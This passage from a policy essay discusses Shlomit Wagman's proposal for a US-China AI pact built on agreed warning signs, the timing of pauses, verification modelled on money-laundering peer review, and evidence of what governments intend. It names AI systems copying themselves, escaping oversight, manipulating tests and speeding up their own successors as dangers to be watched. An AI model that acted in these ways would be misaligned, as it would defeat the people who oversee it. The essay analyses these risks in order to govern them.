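
### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the two powers could agree on a limit even though they do not trust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), published shortly before Xi's visit, she starts from the problem in Conitzer's game, that restraint makes sense for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival is restrained too. She doubts that Washington and Beijing will soon agree on privacy, censorship, military uses of AI or the values that AI should serve, and thinks they need not try. Both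 would lose if AI systems copied themselves freely, escaped oversight or sped up the development of their own successors.

Wagman advises them to agree in advance on warning signs and on what each side will do when the signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, unusual increases in compute use, and any way of working that makes it much harder for people to see what their AI systems are doing. If the signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous ability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified work would slow down or stop before AI reached that ability.

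This is the one proposal close to the September diplomacy that names automated AI research directly. It also avoids some of the trouble with a fixed red line, because negotiators would only have to decide how fast the share of research done by AI may grow before they act, not exactly when research becomes a closed loop. They could use several signs at once, so a company that disguised one might still be detected through another.

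Timing a slowdown would be difficult. On Anthropic's index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If a pact required a slowdown at 50%, Anthropic would reach that level almost six months after August if the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, or in about five weeks if it kept multiplying as fast as it had since February. Diplomats would have to agree on the terms without knowing which trend would hold. Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold based on rapid growth.

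A pact would also have to settle which countries must pause when one reaches the agreed threshold. The leading country will usually reach it first. If the United States were six months ahead and paused for three months while China continued, it would lose half its lead. If both had to pause as soon as either reached the threshold, the United States would keep its lead, but China would have to pause because of something an American company did. The United States would prefer the second rule, and China has little reason to accept it unless it gets something in return or fears loss of control as much as falling behind.

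Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and expensive enough, that keeping the agreement makes sense. Embedded evaluators could help inside a company, but she points out that they do not tell one government what happens in a rival's laboratories.

Her background is in fighting money laundering, where governments that distrust one another still cooperate. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that includes both the United States and China. Its members review one another's laws, and it publishes lists of countries with serious failings. It cannot fine anyone, but banks become wary of listed countries, which makes business there more expensive.

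A similar body for AI could put real pressure on a small country that sheltered a secret laboratory. It would struggle with the countries that matter most, because a penalty that depends on access to markets is weakest against the largest markets. In 2016 the task force's reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but the task force never put it on the list. Wagman's pact doesn't require trust, but each side must still believe that it would catch the other cheating in time.

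### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what governments will do as definitions and inspections improve.

| Development | If states mainly want the prize | If the limit is mainly too new or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese officials agree on a definition of self-improvement | They still refuse any limit or find fault with the definition | They begin to discuss reports and thresholds |
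| Engineers demonstrate a check that protects company secrets | Governments raise new objections | Governments try it on a few data centres |
| Signatories of the September call revise their text | They name self-improvement, while Washington and Beijing stay away | They name it once experts agree on what it means, and some great powers join |
| Governments decide what to pay for | Money goes to secret research and protected data centres | Both powers also spend seriously on verification |
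| Records of the talks become public | One side proposed a limit and the other rejected it | Nobody proposed one, or both sides struggled with the wording |

Spending on verification may be the most telling of these signs, because it costs more than a speech. A government that would accept a limit if it could verify one has a strong reason to develop ways to check compliance. But one that wants the prize may still pay for a small programme to look reasonable, so it matters how much the government spends and whether it lets foreign experts test the results.

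Governments will soon have more chances to show what they want. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the United Kingdom wants to use its G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement. Governments could begin by asking for regular reports on how much of the AI research at each country's largest companies is led by AI systems, and who approves it. This would be a much smaller concession than a ban. A state might still refuse out of ordinary military secrecy, but it could hardly blame the lack of a definition, because Anthropic, one of the leading companies, already publishes a figure of this kind.
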